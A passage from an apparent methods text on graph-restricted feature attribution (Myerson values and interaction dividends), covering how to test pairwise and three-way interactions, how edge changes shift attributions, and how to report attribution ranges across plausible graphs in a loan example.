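If S is empty, the result is the dividend of the pair. A path of 15 features omits 91 pairs, so computing it for all of them takes 91 evaluations beyond the 120 that the Myerson value needs. The subtraction matters because a large coalition value is not evidence of an interaction. In one of Shan and Chu's examples, three players are worth 90 together, but their joint dividend is zero because two pairs account for all of it.

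An empty S misses interactions that appear only when a third feature is present. If savings, income and length of employment had a three-way interaction of 6, savings and length of employment would seem independent without income, but the formula would give 6 with income present. Testing only with income present can also miss interactions, since a pair interaction of 6 and a three-way interaction of −6 would cancel. It is therefore better to test each pair with S empty and with a few random sets, though this can still miss a rare interaction. The test can also flag a three-way interaction that the graph already covers, so the analyst should check whether a connected coalition explains it before adding an edge.

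Lee and colleagues recommend changing one edge of the graph at a time, recalculating the attributions after each change, and ranking the edges by how much the attributions shift. An analyst can use the ranking to decide which edges are worth an expert's time, but not to identify which edges are wrong, because a correct edge can also have a large effect.

Changing edges one at a time can also miss errors that matter only in combination. Suppose three features share only a three-way interaction of 12, and the graph joins every pair. Deleting any one edge leaves them connected, so the attributions do not change and every edge looks unimportant. Deleting two edges disconnects one of the features, and the attributions lose the 12 points. Testing some pairs of deletions would catch this case, though the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of edges. For a causal graph, the analyst should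 also try reversing each uncertain arrow, since testing only additions and deletions can understate the risk.

**Report several plausible graphs.** When sources disagree about the structure, an analyst can report the range of results. In the loan example, either savings or income could come first. Together with the unrestricted calculation, the two orders give these ranges:

| Feature | Lowest attribution | Highest attribution |
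|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 22 |
| Income | 22 | 36 |
| Length of employment | 6 | 8 |

Length of employment contributes least under all three calculations, so the bank can report that with some confidence. Income mattered more than three times as much as savings only if savings come first, so the bank should not report that ratio.

These ranges depend on which graphs the analyst considers plausible and are not confidence intervals. Adding one far-fetched graph could widen them a great deal. They can also be too narrow if all the graphs share a mistake, which can happen when they all come from one language model or from experts trained in the same field. It helps to include at least one graph from someone who worked independently and to state which assumptions all the graphs share.
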